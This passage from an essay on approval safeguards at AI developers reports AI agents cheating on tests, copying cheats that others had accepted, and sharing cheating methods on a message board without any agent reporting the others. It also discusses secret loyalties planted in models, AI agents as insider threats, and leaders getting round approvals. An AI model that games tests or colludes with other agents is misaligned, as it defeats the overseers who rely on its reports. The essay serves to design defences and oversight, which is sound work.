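
Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, mainly when they came before anyone had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82 per cent if it was marked as accepted. This suggests that approvers should see one another's objections but not one another's approvals. Horten's experiment with human officials also suggests hiding approvals, since pairs who could chat accepted bribes together more often than pairs who could not.

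The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so no company's models are reliably the honest ones. Using models from different developers as reviewers would still be safer than using several copies of one model. If someone had built a secret loyalty into that model, every copy would share it, and three approvals would give no more protection than one.

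A developer also cannot assume that AI agents will report each other. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI agents used a message board to share ways of cheating on a task. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. The agents that found the board may already have been looking for ways to cheat, so they may not be typical.

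*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should treat AI models with privileged access as potential insider threats. Most official definitions refer to people and so exclude AI models. Approval rules need a similar update, because if an employee can instruct the AI that approves his request, the request has only one person's approval.

### Leaders who can change the rules

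A chief executive who can't get an approval may be able to get around the requirement by dismissing the approver, declaring an emergency or rewriting the policy.

Anthropic's policy has changed substantially since 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the February 2026 rewrite as the most significant update so far. The old version committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new one separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the industry. Anthropic made the change openly and explained it, and the change does not resemble a power grab. But it shows that a voluntary commitment lasts only as long as the people who control it want to keep it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy now propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting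 a separate group of trustees.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but says that some, such as contract terms with a government, need another party's consent to change, and that removing the others would be awkward and visible. It also expects many leaders to be opportunists, who would take power if it were easy but would not spend years dismantling controls to get it. CERT's cases of insiders who simply used the access they had fit this expectation, although stealing from an employer is very different from seizing a state. Internal approvals would probably do little to stop a determined founder with a loyal board.

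### Designs that the evidence favours

At least one approver should come from a reporting line that the requester does not control, and preferably from outside the company. The requester should have no say in choosing that approver. Anthropic requires reviewers from the outside organisations that assess its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company and no family member, partner or housemate working there. Employees can't meet the financial requirement, but a developer could apply the rule on personal ties to them. That rule would have left gaps at FTX, whose chief executive had long-standing personal ties to his closest subordinates, because it does not cover friends or former partners.

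When an approver refuses a request, it should go to someone the requester does not control, not to a more agreeable colleague. Changing the rule, replacing an approver or using an emergency exception should be at least as hard as getting the original approval. Otherwise a plotter will use whichever of these is easiest to avoid needing that approval.

A waiting period before an irreversible step would give people time to report it. Reports should go to someone outside the company who has the power to stop the step, and the law should protect whoever makes them. Frauds in ACFE's 2026 survey were shorter at organisations with a formal reporting channel, but their median length there was still 11 months. A waiting period of a few days therefore seems too short unless approvers and witnesses already know whom to call.

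Strict rules slow down research, and staff who have to approve hundreds of requests a week will soon stop reading them. It makes sense to save the strictest rule for a few actions, such as copying weights, running models without safeguards and changing how the company trains the models that will build later ones. Forethought recommends that a test team try to insert a secret loyalty or get unauthorised access under realistic conditions. The team could also check whether approvers are paying attention by sending them requests that any careful approver should refuse, some of them apparently from the chief executive, and counting how many are approved.
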